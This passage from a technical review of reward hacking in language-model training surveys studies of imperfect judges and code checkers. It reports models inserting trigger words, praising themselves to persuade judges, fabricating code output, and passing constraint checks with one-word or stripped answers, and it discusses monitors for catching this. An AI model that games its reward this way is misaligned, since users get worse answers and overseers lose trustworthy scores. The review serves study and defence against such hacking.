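False acceptances were worse. A checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned full marks, so the models had nothing left to learn from.

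Rewarding the two keywords led to different results because the model responded differently when it used each one. A response that opened politely usually went on to do the sum properly, so rewarding the polite word did little harm beyond removing the incentive to improve. When the model used the programming word, it tended to write code and then make up the output, so rewarding that word taught it to stop doing the sum. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the programming word, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

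Egashira and colleagues measure this with the "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse the responses containing the trigger truly are, on average, than the others in their group. When a trigger was common, a negative conditional advantage led to collapse and a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because the genuine part of the reward discouraged them.

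By analogy, a judge that accepts any response with an archaic greeting would probably cause performance on the Shakespeare instruction to plateau. A good answer can include the greeting, but the model would have no reason to make the rest Shakespearean. A judge that accepts an overview with no titles could do much more damage, since the overview takes the place of book recommendations.

A low error rate at the start of training gives little protection against exploitation. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because training kept pushing them in the same direction. A high J at the start also gives little protection. The stricter illustrative judge has a J of 0.75 on ordinary responses, but if the model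 learns to put a trigger in every flawed response, the false acceptance rate rises to 1 and J falls to zero or just below.

Using an accurate checker for some of the training steps helped. When it was used for one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing the collapse required using it for one step in two, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

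Training also exploits faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge scored a certain kind of generic opening too highly, and 94% of the model's outputs came to consist of only that opening. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. Larger judges were not reliably safer.

### How long a model takes to find a bias

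Real judges have many overlapping biases, which makes it hard to tell when a model has started to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a known bias. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored each response against a checklist, and a second copy added 0.5 if the response had a particular feature (certain words, a tone of blessing, self-praise or a set format). The researchers trained the model on the total score and tracked the two parts separately.

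They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of the four features on two datasets, VerInstruct and HealthBench (medical conversations with criteria written by doctors). The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step by which the total had clearly diverged from the checklist score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Step |
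|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Within each dataset, the model took longer to discover the bias when the ratio was lower. A likely reason is that training on the genuine part of the reward also makes any feature that tends to appear in good responses more common. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

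Once a model had found a bias, it usually exploited it quickly. The exception was the format, which may have been harder for the model to write. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the format only 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

The model might have found the bias in the two runs without hacking if it had trained for longer. A short trial run can miss this kind of problem with a judge, since 100 steps would have revealed only two of the six cases.

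The exploits also made the model worse at following instructions. On IFBench, which is graded by code, the model scored 31.7% before training and 33.3% after training on VerInstruct without a planted bias. With a bias, it scored between 23.7% and 27.3%. A test graded by a judge can miss an exploit or even reward it. On Arena-Hard, which relies on a judge's overall preference, the model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5%, compared with 8.5% for the model trained without a bias.

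### Weak judges and incomplete checklists

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for hacking with ordinary judges that had no planted bias. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own checklist. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same checklists, but training never used the panel's verdicts.

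Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, which probably undercounts the errors.

| Training judge | Subject | Share of newly credited criteria that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
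| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, false acceptances made up only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts. The share is much higher among new credits because they occur where training has changed the response, and a change that fools the judge is rewarded as much as a real improvement. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

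Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit, and sorted the explanations into three groups. In 36%, the criterion asked for several things and the response had only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the response only implied. In 29%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three groups made up nearly the same proportions for both. Atomic questions, which each check one thing, should reduce the first group, and the second might shrink if the question says that the response must state the point outright.

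A better judge can't make up for what a checklist leaves out. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists. Without them, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

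This may be because about 90% of the checklists' weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid, such as errors. A model can earn most of the points by adding material. Responses did get longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with rebalanced checklists, so the evidence is a correlation. They also ran each configuration only once, and used models rather than people for the reference verdicts.

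Lists of constraints may be less prone to this than medical checklists, because many constraints are limits. In the Shakespeare instruction, the word limit stops a model from earning points by padding. But none of the four constraints requires the descriptions of the books to be true. RLCF's universal requirement partly fills such gaps, as do the criteria that He and colleagues added after their models praised their own answers to persuade the judge.

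A judge that reasons before it answers seems harder to exploit, up to a point. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with judges that don't reason got steadily higher scores from the training judge but eventually got lower scores from a stronger reference judge. Models trained with reasoning judges got very high scores from both the training judge and the reference judge. Gupta and Joshi add that these models' outputs were fooling the reference judge too.

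### When the code is right and the answer is bad

Flattery can't raise a score computed by code, but the score covers only what the code checks. Yoon and colleagues trained five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on IFTrain's prompts, using the share of constraints met as the reward. The share of IFBench prompts on which the models met every constraint rose from an average of 26.98% to 44.93%, but the quality of their answers to the underlying request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

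One prompt was to define four musical terms in a list with unusual markers in place of bullet points. The original model defined the terms but didn't use the markers. After training, it used the markers and listed the four terms without definitions, and this response passed. Another prompt was to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, and the trained model replied with a single word.

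The programs made no mistake in these cases, and their J is close to 1 when measured against the constraint. But their false acceptance rate is high when judged by what the user wanted, and the model can trigger a false acceptance just by leaving things out. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where training had turned a fail into a pass, and by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both before and after training.

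This is a reason to be cautious about the high IFEval scores that other researchers have got by training with code rewards, because IFEval doesn't test whether a response answers the request. The same problem appears in released models. Three OLMo 3 models have published versions from before and after online training with verifiable rewards. All three met more constraints after the training and gave worse answers, although the training also covered other tasks.

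### CALIF

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. By Bayes' rule, if x is the request, c the constraints and y the response, then

```
p(y | x, c)  ∝  p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)
```

The first factor on the right is high when the response meets the constraints, and the second is high when the response is a likely answer to the request without the constraints. Code rewards only the first. If someone had asked for definitions, for example, the second factor would be low for a bare list of four terms.

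A language model can estimate the second factor because it assigns a probability to every token. But directly rewarding high probability created a new exploit. The smallest model learned to write long, repetitive text because each token in it is easy to predict. Its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Their method, CALIF, rewards a range of probabilities instead. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. CALIF then computes the average log-probability per token of each answer, given the request alone. This value is called L0 for the constrained answer and L1 for the unconstrained one, and L0 is normally lower. During training, the original model scores each new response in the same way.

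```
below L0:           reward = share of constraints met
from L0 to L1:      reward = share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if that share is above 0
above L1:           reward = 0
```

Archaic English is an improbable reply to a plain request for books, but that doesn't count against a good response to the Shakespeare instruction, because the answer that sets L0 was also an attempt at Shakespeare's tone. A response gets no bonus if it is less probable than that attempt, because it may have drifted away from the request, or if it is more probable than an ordinary answer, because it has probably become repetitive.

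| Average over five models | Prompts with every constraint met | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Code rewards | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept the quality of the answers but gave up more than half of the gain in constraints met. Some of that gain was worth little because it came from answers such as a single word. On FollowBench, ComplexBench and part of AdvancedIF, which cover a wider range of requirements, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while code rewards alone beat them in 14.

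Both limits on the range were necessary. For the smallest model, quality fell to 2.16 without the lower limit and to 3.51 without the upper one. A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. With a penalty large enough to restore the original quality, the model met every constraint on only 23.0% of prompts, compared with 22.2% before training and 28.8% with CALIF.

Adding a judge's opinion to the code reward was more competitive with CALIF. For two of the models, Yoon and colleagues replaced the probability bonus with one for responses that a judge rated above average. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, answer quality was higher than with CALIF for both models (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), but the share of prompts on which they met all the constraints was two to three percentage points lower. CALIF takes less computation because it needs no extra model and no written judgements.

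All of these quality scores come from language models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. It was told to judge depth and creativity as well as accuracy, which may favour longer answers, and the models trained on code rewards wrote short ones. Some loss of quality may also be reasonable to expect when following an awkward constraint. The single-word explanation is clearly bad, but without human ratings the size of the average drop is uncertain. CALIF also cannot check facts, so a fluent answer with invented book titles could easily fall within the range.

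### Rejection sampling and iterated DPO

Apart from the opening calculation, the training results above come from online reinforcement learning, and the factor J doesn't carry over directly to filtering. J is the difference between the rates at which a judge accepts good and bad responses, but filtering depends on their ratio. A filter that checks one constraint multiplies the odds that a response is good by (1 − b)/a. In the Python experiment, two judges have a J of 0.3. If 75% of responses meet the constraint, the judge that makes only false rejections accepts no bad responses, while 19% of the responses that the other judge accepts are bad.

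Exploitable errors carry over, but they grow little in one round. In the opening example, the phrase went from 2% of responses to 6%. DPO could spread it faster, because each pair that wrongly favours the phrase also trains the model away from a response without it.

The clearest sign that training exploits such weaknesses in practice is that RLCF's early models wrote overviews instead of answers. RLCF trains with DPO, so a model can learn an exploit without online training. UltraIF's scores on program-graded tests didn't collapse over three rounds of DPO, but those tests wouldn't detect a decline in answer quality.

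Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, compared online and offline training more directly. They treated a large reward model as the true judge and used it to label preference pairs. They either trained on these pairs with DPO or used the pairs to train a second reward model, an imperfect copy of the first, which supplied the rewards for online training. The table shows how often the true judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. The online rows use the paper's own training objective.

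| Training | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the true judge's pairs | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Online, rewards from the true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online, rewards from the imperfect copy | 57.3% | 52.9% |

When training used the imperfect copy of the true judge, rewards from the copy kept rising while rewards from the true judge fell. Online training was therefore the best choice with an accurate judge and the worst with a faulty one. Sun and colleagues also found that both online and offline training improved over three rounds, but the true judge supplied the labels each time. Repeated DPO with a faulty judge's labels remains largely untested.

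*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO instead overfits to its fixed dataset. That is true of a single round, but if the developer samples new responses after each round and has the same judge grade them, the judge is again scoring a model that has adapted to the judge's mistakes.

Filtered data can also make a model more likely to hack in later training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first trained on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Within 100 steps of online training, two of the six were using the exploit, and their real performance collapsed. Choosing the solutions by their true correctness removed the problem. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training with DPO makes hacking worse in later online training. A developer who plans to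 follow with online training should therefore be stricter about false acceptances in the first dataset than the results of training on it alone would suggest.

### Warning signs during training

The training reward is the only number every developer has, but it doesn't show when a model starts exploiting weaknesses in the judge or code, and other measurements are more informative. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward was highest at or very near the final checkpoint, even when the panel's scores had peaked much earlier.

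| What to measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Score from a second, stronger checker on the same responses | It stalls or falls while the training reward rises |
| False acceptance rate on the model's latest responses | It is higher than at the start |
| Spread of rewards within a group | Nearly every response earns full marks |
| Response length | It rises steadily with checklists, or drops sharply with code |
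| Probability of the response given the request alone | It falls well below the original model's level |
| Wording and structure of the highest-scoring responses | They share a feature that was rare early on |

Training can make responses longer or shorter. Checklists that reward content led to longer responses, while code rewards cut the smallest model's responses from 485 tokens to 152 in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues. That model's average log-probability given the request alone also fell, from −1.50 to −5.91.

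The second checker should differ from the first. If the first is a judge, the second could be a panel of models from other developers, with some of its verdicts compared against people's. If the first is code, the second has to be something that reads the answer. A few hundred prompts may be enough, since Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 per subject. It is also worth asking the second checker for an overall preference without the checklist, because every judge that uses a checklist will miss the same failure if the checklist omits it.

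Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no second judge. The model writes responses with the checklist in its prompt, and the measure compares how probable those responses are with and without the checklist. If training is working, the model should learn to write such responses without the checklist, and the gap between the two probabilities should close. In their four runs, the measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. With the weak judge, it then levelled off or got worse, which was the signal to stop training.

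Reading the responses also helps, provided the reader compares early ones with late ones. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that does this using the training logs, without access to the planted bonus. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. A simpler monitor that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the runs, because self-praise in one response can look harmless until someone notices that all the others now contain it.

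Any of these signs is a reason to audit the judge again on current responses and to return to a checkpoint from before the change. Correcting the question and continuing to train may not be enough, since the model will already have learned the habit.
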